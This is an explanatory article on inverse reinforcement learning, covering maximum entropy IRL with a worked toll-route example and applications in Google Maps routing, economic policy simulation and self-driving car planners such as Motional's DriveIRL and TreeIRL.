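# Inverse reinforcement learning: what it has achieved in practice and whether it will matter for future AI systems

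## What inverse reinforcement learning is and how it infers a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine learning methods that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent can be a taxi driver, a pilot, an animal or another computer program. The methods take a record of the agent's behaviour and produce a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how good it is for the agent. Researchers have used such methods to estimate, from taxi routes alone, how many extra seconds of driving a driver would accept to avoid a turn.

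Economists and psychologists want a reward function because it states precisely what someone values. Engineers want one so that a machine can use it to learn to do a task well, including in situations that nobody demonstrated.

### Reinforcement learning and its inverse

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function that somebody has written down. A program tries actions, collects rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five ingredients:

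- a set of states s, the situations the agent can be in, such as the stretch of road a car is on;
- a set of actions a, such as the turns available at the next junction;
- transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- the reward function r(s,a);
- a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

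A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes the expected value of r(s₀,a₀) + γr(s₁,a₁) + γ²r(s₂,a₂) + …, summed to the end of the task.

The reward function for chess is simply 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Programs that trained on that reward by playing against themselves have overtaken the best human players. For most tasks, the reward is harder to specify. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work in economics and machine learning, repeats an older complaint that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on which reward would get a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. For driving, an engineer could list the things that matter, such as red lights, pavements and pedestrians, but would then have to weight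 each one. *Learning from humans*, an introductory article in The Gradient, asks its readers to imagine deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the researcher knows the states, the actions and usually the transition probabilities, but not the reward. The researcher also has a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and the actions someone took in them. The task is to find a reward function under which those actions make sense. Many different reward functions will usually do this, so every IRL method also needs a principle for choosing among them.

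### Copying, inferring and asking

The obvious alternative to inferring a reward is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to repeat the demonstrated actions. Each recorded state is an input, and the action the person took there is the correct answer. This needs no theory of why people act as they do, and Rawat and Rust point out that it does not require the demonstrated actions to be good. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list simplicity as its advantage and lack of robustness as its drawback, because the demonstrations cover only a limited set of states and the policy has little data to guide it outside them.

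IRL needs more at the start, namely an assumption about how people turn their preferences into choices and a way to compute what an agent with a given reward would do. In return, it produces a reward function, which remains meaningful when the surroundings change. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who gave the field its modern form, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient. Whether inferred rewards fit that description in practice is contested.

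A researcher can also show people two attempts at a task, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to many such answers. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a trade-off between these comparisons and demonstrations. Demonstrations are easy to gather in bulk (for example, a car manufacturer can record its customers as they drive), but they provide little information about states that the demonstrators never entered. Comparisons can cover those states, but they require more mental effort from the person who answers.

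The term "inverse reinforcement learning" has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, which both surveys use, it means inferring a reward from demonstrations. In the wide sense, it means inferring a reward from any human data about what is better, including stated comparisons. The wide sense includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. People who disagree about whether IRL is a specialist tool for robots and route planners or a foundation of modern AI may be using the term in different senses.

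### Where the field came from

The inverse problem is older than reinforcement learning. In the early 1960s control engineers could compute the best way to steer a system once they had a performance index, a formula for how well the system was doing, but they struggled to write the index. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a 1965 report for NASA by Obermayer and Muckler, describes designers who tried one index after another until the result looked good. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman had asked the reverse question of which performance indices make a given control law optimal. He answered it for systems with linear dynamics, a single control variable and quadratic costs. The restrictions mattered because with a free choice of cost function any control system counts as optimal, even an unstable one. Obermayer and Muckler applied the idea to mathematical models of human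 operators, on the assumption that a person at the controls is trying to optimise something. Their data were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the assumption. In the 1980s economists, including John Rust, developed a closely related method, called dynamic discrete choice, for estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices.

Ng and Russell brought the question into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They worked out all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, found that there were many, and proposed picking the one that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that a machine can perform nearly as well as an expert, as judged by the expert's unknown reward function, without recovering that function. Both methods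 still had trouble with people who are inconsistent or make mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) addressed this in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by building randomness into the model of the demonstrator, and their approach became the standard one. Gleave and Toyer call its later refinement the most popular formulation of IRL. The same principle is still in use, for example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which extends it to very large populations of interacting agents.

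### How maximum entropy IRL works

The method begins with features, the measurable properties of a state or action that might matter to the agent. For a road, these could be minutes of travel and dollars of toll. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features, which covered road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. In the basic version, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the method infers the weights, written θ.

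Abbeel and Ng had shown why it is useful to match feature totals. If a driver's reward is a weighted sum of minutes and tolls, any policy with the same expected minutes and tolls as the driver earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. Many policies produce the same totals, so Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random policy that still matches. Any less random policy would favour some paths over others without support from the data.

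That principle leads to a rule called Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. A person picks an action worth one unit more than another about 2.7 times as often, and picks two actions of equal value equally often. Gleave and Toyer treat the randomness as a model of human error, so a driver's odd detour counts as a random mistake and does not ruin the estimate. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust review, the driver makes no mistake and is responding to things the researcher cannot see, such as an errand on the way. Both interpretations give the same formula under a suitable assumption about those hidden influences.

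The calculation then goes in a loop.

1. Start with any weights θ. Zeros will do.

2. Work out how good each action is for an agent with those weights, counting everything that follows from it. This takes two equations:

   Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

   V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), with the sum running over the actions available in s.

Q is the value of taking an action and V is the value of being in a state. Each equation uses the other's result, so a computer recalculates the values for every state until they barely change.

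3. Turn the values into choice probabilities: π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

4. Run that policy forward from the starting points of the demonstrations, and add up the expected total of each feature.

5. Compare these with the average totals in the demonstrations. Where people accumulated more of a feature than the model predicts, raise its weight. Where they accumulated less, lower it.

6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the totals match.

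The gap between observed and expected totals in step 5 is the gradient of the likelihood, the direction in which to move the weights to make the demonstrations more probable. The loop therefore ends at the weights under which the recorded behaviour was most likely. Ziebart and colleagues note that the problem is convex when the outcome of each action is certain, as on a road map, so the search cannot get stuck on a second-best answer.

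The formula for V differs from the one in ordinary reinforcement learning, which takes the largest Q. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate why this matters with three equally good paths between two points. Path 3 leaves from the first junction, while paths 1 and 2 share a road at first and split later. If V were the largest Q, the shared road and path 3 would look equally good at the first junction. Half the drivers would take path 3 and a quarter would take each of the others, only because of where the road forks. The log-sum formula adds log 2 to the value of the shared road, because two equally good paths lie beyond it. Two thirds of the drivers then take that road, and each path gets a third of the total.

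The 2008 version maximised the entropy of whole paths, which includes randomness in the environment as well as in the agent's choices. Gleave and Toyer show that this biases the model towards risky actions when outcomes are uncertain. Ziebart's later work replaced path entropy with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices given what the agent knows at the time. The equations in step 2 use causal entropy.

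Nearly all the computation happens in step 2. For each new guess at the weights, the computer has to solve a complete planning problem, then discard the solution when the weights change. According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep through the states takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. If a robot arm is described by six continuous quantities, each divided into ten steps, there are a million states, and one sweep takes a trillion operations per action. Each sweep is only guaranteed to shrink the error by the factor γ, so with γ at 0.99, a single adjustment of the weights can take about 460 sweeps if the error has to be made a hundred times smaller.

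Road maps are much easier to handle than this, because each stretch of road leads to only a few others. The Pittsburgh network that Ziebart and colleagues used had over 300,000 road segments but only about 900,000 transitions between them. Even so, each destination required a slightly different MDP, and to save time the team compared each trip only with a limited class of reasonably good paths. Later methods replace the table of values with a neural network, or run the inner solver for only a few steps before adjusting the reward again. These shortcuts made IRL usable on bigger problems, but they lose the exactness of the original loop.

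### An example with three routes

A small invented example shows how the inference works, leaving out the computationally demanding part. Suppose that drivers choose among three routes to the same place, and a researcher records how many take each.

| Route | Minutes | Toll | Share of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | none | 20.7% |
| B | 14 | $3.00 | 37.7% |
| C | 17 | $0.50 | 41.6% |

There is one decision and then the trip is over, so the value of a route is just its reward: the weight on a minute times the minutes, plus the weight on a dollar times the toll. Call the weights m and d. Under Boltzmann rationality, the logarithm of the ratio of two shares equals the difference between the two values. The log of 37.7 over 20.7 is 0.6, and the log of 41.6 over 20.7 is 0.7. Route B is six minutes shorter than A and costs $3 more, while C is three minutes shorter and costs 50 cents more.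 That gives two equations:

−6m + 3d = 0.6

−3m + 0.5d = 0.7

The solution is m = −0.3 and d = −0.4. Each minute lowers a route's value by 0.3 and each dollar lowers it by 0.4, so drivers treat a minute as worth 0.3/0.4 of a dollar, or $0.75. The size of the weights depends on how much randomness the researcher assumes. Doubling the assumed randomness would double both weights, but a minute would still be worth $0.75.

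The loop from the previous section reaches the same weights by repeated correction. With both weights at zero, the model spreads drivers evenly over the routes and predicts an average trip of 17 minutes and $1.17 in tolls. The real averages are 16.5 minutes and $1.34. So the first correction rightly lowers the weight on minutes, but it also raises the weight on tolls, which wrongly implies that drivers like paying them. Later rounds correct the toll weight. If the weights were −0.3 on minutes and zero on tolls, the model would send 64% of drivers down route B and predict an average of $2.04 in tolls. That is well above what drivers really pay, so the loop would lower the toll weight below zero. Both averages match only when the weights are −0.3 on minutes and −0.4 on tolls.

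Suppose the city opens a fourth route that takes 12 minutes and costs $5. With these weights, the route has a value of −5.6, and about 24% of drivers are predicted to use it. A policy that only copied the old shares could not make this prediction.

The calculation assumed that the researcher knew which features mattered and that drivers were Boltzmann-rational. If route C runs along a river, and drivers value the view at 0.3, the same shares lead to weights of −0.15 per minute and −0.1 per dollar. A minute is then worth $1.50, twice the earlier answer. Both sets of weights reproduce the shares exactly, so the researcher could not tell from the table that a feature was missing. The two equations also return a pair of weights when drivers are not Boltzmann-rational, for example when they choose by habit or when half of them follow a navigation app without looking at the toll. Real people do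 depart from the rule, often in systematic ways.

### What is in dispute

Real applications involve thousands or millions of choices instead of one, and nobody can list the features with confidence. The remaining questions are what IRL has achieved in working systems and whether it will matter for future AI systems.

The record shows much of what inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has achieved in practice, but researchers disagree about whether it will matter for future AI systems. Some hold that it already matters a great deal, because companies train language models on rewards inferred from human judgements, which is IRL in the broad sense. Others argue that advanced AI will have to infer what people want, since nobody can write it down completely. Another group would use IRL to work out what goals an AI system or any other agent is pursuing. Sceptics think that the field has moved on,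 and that other training methods now get the useful results without inferring a reward from behaviour.

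## Results in route planning and economics

The case for IRL as a practical tool comes from fields where people choose among known options and their choices are recorded. GPS traces show which roads drivers take, and a fiction app logs which chapters readers open and pay for. Of the results in this section, only the work at Google Maps changed a product. The others are predictions of behaviour, or simulations of a price or tax that people had not yet faced.

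### From taxis to a map of the world

Road networks suit IRL unusually well because each turn has a predictable result, every trip has a clear end, and a computer can measure most of what drivers might care about. The Pittsburgh taxi study that introduced maximum entropy IRL in 2008 was an early test. Rawat and Rust write that its model correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths among trips held out from training. That figure appears to be the average overlap between the predicted and actual routes, and predicting every turn of a trip is much harder.

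Zhao and Liang (2023) did similar work on taxi traces from Shanghai with a newer method, adversarial IRL. One neural network learns to distinguish real trips from simulated ones, and training adjusts the reward until the network can no longer distinguish the two. Rawat and Rust attribute the success in Shanghai to the certainty of road networks and to the modest goal of reproducing observed trips rather than predicting what drivers would do if conditions changed. A neural network's reward is also hard to interpret, so Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple choice model to imitate the neural one and read drivers' preferences from the simple model.

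The largest project of this kind is Google's. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward to a worldwide network of 200 million states, each a stretch of road. Their demonstrations were trips people had made using the app's navigation. The team removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, then split two weeks of the remaining trips by date into 110 million for training and 10 million for testing. The average drive was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 road segments. The inputs for each segment were its predicted travel time and properties such as length, surface, speed limit and road type.

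Even one adjustment of the reward needed more fast memory than a computer had, so the team divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. A region had to be at least the size of a metropolitan area, because the method has to consider all reasonable routes between the start and end of a trip (Barnes, 2023, *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*). The team also simplified the map, for example by merging a segment with the next one where drivers had no choice of turn. Together with a tidier layout of large junctions, this made training 2.7 times as fast. The final model still took 1.4 GPU-years to train, or about 17 months on one graphics processor.

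### Planning ten segments ahead

On a road map, the planning step of maximum entropy IRL sums over every possible path to the destination, however roundabout. This sum can diverge to infinity because, although each long path is less likely than a short one, the number of paths can grow with length faster than their probability shrinks. On a simplified map where every junction offers two onward roads of equal cost, the sum is finite only if that cost is above log 2, or about 0.69. Barnes and colleagues found that training became unstable when rewards came close to zero, and they proved that this kind of divergence was the cause.

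Their own algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), avoids the problem by using the expensive calculation only near the driver. It treats people as weighing up many options for the next few turns, and as thinking of the rest of the journey simply as the best route from there. The number of segments in the detailed part is the horizon, H. One update of the reward works like this:

1. With the current rewards, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best route to the destination from every segment. The total reward along that route becomes the segment's starting value.

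2. The computer applies the maximum entropy equations for Q and V to those values H times. This gives each turn a probability that reflects every branch within the next H segments, and only the single best route beyond them.

3. From each point on a recorded trip, the computer works out two continuations. One follows the model's probabilities for H segments and then the shortest path. The other begins with the turn that the driver really took and then continues in the same way.

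4. The update raises the rewards of segments that appear more in the continuation with the driver's turn, and lowers the rewards of segments that appear more in the other.

Several older methods are special cases of RHIP. With an infinite horizon, RHIP is maximum entropy IRL. With a horizon of one, it is Bayesian IRL, which assumes that people choose each turn according to the best route that follows it. With a horizon of zero, it is maximum margin planning, which has no randomness and assumes the driver takes the best route. A horizon of ten worked best in the team's trials, training 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL and matching slightly more routes. The researchers suggest that this horizon does well because people plan in this mixed way, although they did not test that explanation separately.

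Learning a reward rather than a policy has another practical advantage. The reward of each road segment stays the same whatever the destination, so Google can compute every segment's reward once, store the results in a database, and answer each request with a fast search for the best path. A policy depends on the destination, so a policy stored as a table would need a separate set of entries for each of the 200 million possible destinations. A neural network could compress that table, but it would have to run again at every step of every requested route, which Barnes and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for many online services.

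### Where the 16–24% gain came from

Barnes and colleagues report a 16–24% improvement in route quality "at a global scale". They measure quality as the share of recorded trips that the suggested route matches exactly. Both numbers are relative gains over a baseline that took the fastest route and added hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% of trips, a relative increase of about 16%. An exact match is a demanding standard, because one different turn in a hundred counts as a failure. The researchers also measured overlap, the number of segments the two routes share divided by the number in either. Average overlap rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%. The gains in exact matches varied by place, from 3% in Sydney to 43% in Kyoto.

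The 24% is for two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters. The team had no worldwide data for these, so the figure comes from nine test cities, where the team also compared different kinds of reward. All the learned rewards in this table used RHIP, and the percentages measure exact matches.

| Reward used in the test cities | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
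| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear reward | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| A parameter for every segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and a parameter for every segment | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The linear reward, which puts weights on the listed properties of a road, is the closest to textbook IRL. It accounted for 2.8 of the 7.6 points that the best model gained for driving. Replacing it with a neural network added less than one point, while giving every segment its own parameter produced a gain of 6.5 points without any neural network. These segment parameters make up nearly all of the 360 million parameters in the final model, while the linear reward has about 3,900.

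Some of the learned segment parameters corrected errors in the map. Google's data marked a gated road in Nottingham as private property, so the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and people regularly drove through it, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the error. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable where posts blocked the way, and the model learned to avoid it. Barnes and colleagues found these cases by looking for the largest corrections in each region, so the examples do not show how much of the total gain came from correcting map errors.

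Corrections of this kind help drivers in Nottingham, but they are a narrower achievement than learning what drivers want. A parameter specific to one road doesn't apply to new roads or other cities. Preferences about general properties of roads can transfer, though not always well. When the team tested rewards outside the region where it had trained them, a reward from Barcelona lost 9.1% in accuracy in Syracuse, New York, while one from Nottingham did 0.4% better in Barcelona than Barcelona's own.

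The new RHIP algorithm itself contributed little to accuracy. Barnes and colleagues report that it beat the next-best IRL method by 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers, or 0.23 and 0.18 percentage points in the test cities. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce differences that large about 5% and 12% of the time, although the researchers argue that their test overstates the role of chance because both methods were evaluated on the same trips. They found no statistically significant advantage on overlap. RHIP's main benefit was faster training, which matters when a single run takes more than a GPU-year.

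However, some randomness in the model of the driver was essential. With a linear reward, the method without any matched 42.4% of drives in the test cities, slightly fewer than the hand-tuned baseline. The study did not include a policy trained by behaviour cloning, so its accuracy figures do not show whether inferring a reward is more accurate than copying drivers. Its argument for inferring a reward is based instead on the computation needed to serve routes.

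### What a matching route shows about travellers

A high match rate means the app suggests the routes people already take. This is useful evidence about preferences, because drivers know things the map does not contain, such as whether the gate in Nottingham is open. But a driver may take a route out of habit, or because they have never heard of a better one, and suggesting that route still counts as a success. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users really prefer, even after they clean the data carefully.

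The drivers in the data were using navigation, so the app was advising them on routes. When they followed its advice, their trips reflected the app's old routing criteria as much as their own preferences, and a reward fitted to those trips will partly reproduce the old criteria. This also makes the old routes look popular, so if the baseline resembles the system that was advising the drivers, the measured improvement would be too small. Trips on which drivers ignored the advice are the most informative, and the Nottingham correction depended on them. The published results do not separate these trips from those on which drivers followed the advice.

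A better test of benefit is to give some users the new routes and compare them with users who still get the old ones. Barnes reports that the 360-million-parameter model produced "intuitive wins" in live experiments of this type, but he gives no figures for time saved, wrong turns avoided or user satisfaction. The 2024 paper describes the inferred rewards as serving live route requests and the final policy as applied "in a large scale setting" in Google Maps. IRL therefore reached a product with a very large number of users, but the public evidence for its effect there is mainly the match rate. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published application.

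### The economists' version

Dynamic discrete choice, the economists' counterpart of IRL, is a form of structural estimation, in which economists estimate the preferences and beliefs behind behaviour instead of summarising the behaviour itself. A founding example is John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), which models how one man, Harold Zurcher, decided when to replace the engines in a fleet of buses. Replacing an engine early wastes money, and replacing it late means more repairs and breakdowns. In the model, the state is the mileage since the last replacement and the actions are to keep the engine or replace it.

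As in other economic models of this type, Zurcher's choices follow the Boltzmann formula because of things that only he could notice, such as a strange noise from an engine. Suppose that at some mileage he replaced engines in 5% of months. The log of 95/5 is 2.9, so the model would assign replacement a value 2.9 units below keeping the engine. How this gap narrows as mileage rises indicates how fast he expected costs to grow. Using those costs, a researcher can calculate how often he would replace engines if their price doubled, even if the price never changed in the records.

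Rust's procedure for finding the costs solves a planning problem for every trial reward, as maximum entropy IRL does. In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid most of that work. A researcher first estimates from the data how often people take each action in each state, then uses those frequencies to calculate, once, how much of each feature a person can expect to accumulate after each action. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of an action is the weights times these totals, plus a correction for the hidden influences. Finding the weights is then about as easy as fitting a model of one-off choices. But Rawat and Rust explain that errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the weights.

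Economists use inferred rewards to predict how people would respond to an untried policy and whether it would leave them better off. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, and according to Rawat and Rust, the rates had varied too little for anyone to learn the effect of a cut from past data alone. In *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles*, Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues (2022) used nearly 39 million records of Danes keeping, buying and selling cars to estimate what different kinds of household want from a car. Their model also lets prices adjust, because cheaper new cars change the value of used ones.

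They then simulated other tax rates. Lowering the registration tax on new cars raised total tax revenue. Combining a lower registration tax with a higher fuel tax increased overall welfare, revenue and the number of car owners. People also drove less, drove newer cars and emitted less carbon dioxide. An earlier version of the work, *Equilibrium Trade in Automobile Markets* (Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2019), also found substantial gains for consumers from a switch between the two taxes that left revenue unchanged. A government could use these results to choose a tax, but they are simulated and depend on households having the preferences inferred from their behaviour under the old rates.

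Researchers can occasionally check such a prediction. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) studied a Mexican programme that paid families to send their children to school. It had been run as an experiment, with a control group that received no subsidy. Todd and Wolpin estimated a model of family decisions from the control group, and Rawat and Rust report that it accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the families that received the subsidy. This is stronger evidence than a good match with past choices, because a model that only repeated the control group's behaviour would have predicted no change.

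### Pricing fiction by the chapter

Newer work combines the economists' questions with methods from machine learning. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, studied a platform that publishes fiction in instalments. At the end of each episode, a reader can pay for the next one, wait until it becomes free, or give up. The choice depends on how good the story has been and how good the reader expects it to become, so the state has to include the text. Nobody could list the relevant features of thousands of chapters by hand, so the study used adversarial IRL, the method from the Shanghai taxi study, with neural networks that take in the text. It assumed that leaving the platform is worth zero, which gave the other values a fixed reference point.

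They found two main groups of readers in 15 months of reading and payment records, one that tends to pay and one that tends to wait, which together accounted for most of the reading and nearly all of the purchases. In simulations of different pricing rules, free episodes could increase a reader's later purchases because they kept people reading through the weaker parts of a story. The simulations also showed that the platform would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and leaving the weaker ones free. Rawat and Rust say the study was successfully checked against a field experiment, like the Mexican one, but its abstract mentions only the simulations.

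In related work, Lee, Sudhir and Vineet Kumar studied a US fiction platform that had shortened the wait for free episodes, using data on 10,000 series and more than a million users. They compared similar series before and after the change and did not need to infer a reward. Shorter waits led people to read more. Moderate cuts to the wait could raise revenue, while drastic ones could reduce paid reading, except in some series where loyal readers paid more. Such a study gives firmer evidence about changes a company has tried, but an inferred reward is useful for the many price schedules it hasn't tried.

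A company can earn more just by accurately predicting what readers will do, but claims about what is good for readers need more than that, as a study by the Princeton economist Renjie Bao shows. The study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), looked at a US platform that sells short dramas in episodes of about a minute. Viewers add credit to their accounts from a menu on which the price is not proportional to the amount, and Bao used their choices to infer how much they planned to watch. Paying users watched 82.1% more than they had intended. He estimates that a temptation to keep watching lasts 11.2 minutes on average, so each new episode begins well before the last temptation has faded.

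A reward fitted only to viewing records would treat all of that extra viewing as something people wanted. Bao could separate what viewers planned to watch from what they watched in a lapse because he also had their choices from the top-up menu, made before they started watching. In his simulations, longer episodes, default limits and breaks made viewers better off in the long run. All three interrupt the behaviour that a reward inferred from viewing alone would encourage.

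## Results on self-driving cars and robots

In a self-driving car, a learned reward helps determine how hard the car brakes, many times a second, whereas a reward for Google Maps only has to rank roads, and a driver can ignore the result. Researchers have tried learned rewards on helicopters, cars and trucks, and a related method now shapes how some robots walk. Much of this work has been research trials or road tests with a safety driver ready to take over. However, Aurora, an American company that runs driverless freight trucks, has described a reward learned from human driving as part of its planner.

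### Stanford's helicopter

The best-known early result is a model helicopter at Stanford University that flew aerobatics by itself. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2007), Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and colleagues used a reward with 24 features, such as the squared error in position and the squared change in the controls. They recorded a human pilot and ran the algorithm from Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper to find the weights. Many of the intermediate weights were unsafe to fly, so the team followed the IRL procedure by hand, raising or lowering the weights of whichever features differed most from the pilot's flying. The helicopter learned a flip, a roll and two kinds of fast sideways circle.

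*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes a later method that infers the path the pilot was trying to fly. A pilot's attempts at a stunt all differ, and none is quite what the pilot intended. The method treats each attempt as a noisy copy of one intended path, lines the attempts up in time and estimates that path. The helicopter was then rewarded for staying close to the estimated path, and it flew some stunts better than the pilot had.

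### Choosing among candidate trajectories

The planning step of maximum entropy IRL becomes very slow when the states include the continuous positions and speeds of a car and everything around it. Developers of self-driving cars avoid most of that work by having the reward choose from a short list. The details vary, but the usual pattern is this:

1. A generator proposes a set of trajectories, each giving the car's position and speed over the next several seconds.

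2. Written safety rules remove the candidates that could lead to a collision.

3. A reward learned from human driving gives each remaining candidate a score.

4. The car starts to follow the candidate with the highest score, and a fraction of a second later the process begins again.

To train the reward, engineers replay recorded human driving, generate candidate paths for each moment and mark the one closest to what the human did. The Boltzmann formula then turns the candidates' scores into probabilities. For example, if gentle braking scores 2, hard braking 1 and no braking 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the human braked gently, training raises the score for gentle braking relative to the others. The formula covers perhaps a hundred candidates, while the original method has to account for every possible path.

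### Baidu's tuning method

The Chinese technology company Baidu used a variant of inverse reinforcement learning to tune Apollo, its self-driving platform. Apollo's planner already had a reward with terms for smoothness and distance from obstacles, and engineers had been adjusting it by hand. They had to test every adjustment in thousands of simulated and real situations, and a change that helped on motorways could make city driving worse.

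Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced hand adjustment of the reward with a ranking method. For each recorded moment, their software generated random trajectories and assumed only that the human's trajectory would usually be better than most of them. The same small neural network scored the human trajectory and a random one, and training raised the human trajectory's score relative to the random one's. The correction was 20 times as strong when the random trajectory scored higher as when the human one did. Because the comparison used random trajectories, the software never had to find the best possible trajectory for each trial reward. The data came from over 1,000 hours of expert driving and included 718 million frames and 2.8 billion random trajectories.

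The team compared this reward with one from a classifier that learned to separate human trajectories from random ones across all situations. Pooling situations is a problem because a speed that is normal on a motorway would be reckless in a crowded street. In more than 3,400 simulated cases, neither reward led to a collision, but the ranking method gave a smoother ride. Its forward jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stayed within the limit 97.8% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the classifier. Apollo vehicles then drove more than 25,000 miles on roads with the tuned reward between April and July 2018. Fan and colleagues report "good performance" there but give no takeover rate, and they did not compare the learned reward with the hand-tuned one it was meant to replace.

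### Motional's tests in Las Vegas

Motional, an American developer of self-driving cars, has published more detailed road results. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes Motional's planner, DriveIRL. The researchers trained the planner's scorer on 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. They removed lane changes from the data because they mainly wanted the car to follow traffic well.

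DriveIRL's generator usually creates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration, all of which keep to the planned route. For each candidate, the safety filter simulates every other vehicle braking hard while the car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes firmly. If the gap to the vehicle ahead would fall below 1.5 metres, the filter rejects the candidate. A network with about 88,700 parameters scores the rest, using features such as the time to a predicted collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and jerk.

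Safety rules also mattered during training. Normally, the team removed candidate paths that might be unsafe before marking the one closest to the human's path. When they skipped this step, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1% to 3.6%. A human can safely drive close to another car, but the candidate nearest to the human's path may be slightly too close to that car.

On the Las Vegas Strip, DriveIRL drove a car for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route without the safety filter. The operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and otherwise only where the test rules required it, such as in construction zones. With the filter, DriveIRL drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules required it. These distances are too short to say much about safety. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Motional's later paper on DriveIRL's successor, notes that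 DriveIRL had some of the safety problems of imitation learning and needed "multiple takeovers by the safety driver".

TreeIRL keeps the learned scorer, retrained on 1,360 hours of human driving, and replaces the generator. Most of DriveIRL's candidates braked or accelerated too much for the situation, so once the filter had removed the unsafe ones, there might be no comfortable option left. TreeIRL finds candidates with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in Go programs, which simulates sequences of actions and spends more time on those that have gone well so far. The search can choose among five levels of jerk for each half second of an eight-second sequence, which allows about 150 billion sequences. It explores a few hundred, then passes 100 candidates to the scorer.

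Tomov and colleagues tested four planners over 536 miles of public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver in every car. TreeIRL drove 268 of those miles. In this table, more miles per event is better. Test staff reported jerky driving, and software counted uncomfortable braking and brake taps from the cars' logs.

| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per report of jerky driving | Miles per mildly uncomfortable braking | Miles per brake tap |
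|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 1.08 |
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 64.3 | 0.43 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 87.9 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 17.6 | 1.03 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.9 | 13.4 | 15.8 | 1.11 |

TreeIRL had the best takeover rate, and its safety driver never had to step in because the car was following too closely or another driver cut in. The paper describes TreeIRL as close to a hundred times safer than DriveIRL. That is about right for failures to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, which DriveIRL made every 2.6 miles and TreeIRL never made, but TreeIRL was only about 12 times better counting all safety takeovers. The paper also says the road results favour TreeIRL on every measure, but the software recorded less mildly uncomfortable braking with both versions of DriveIRL.

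### What the learned reward added

TreeIRL without its scorer is the tree search alone, so comparing the first and last rows of the table gives a fairly direct estimate of what the learned reward contributed. Adding the learned reward more than doubled the distance between takeovers and nearly quintupled the distance between reports of jerky driving. The software's measures changed less consistently, as mildly uncomfortable braking became half as frequent but brake taps hardly changed.

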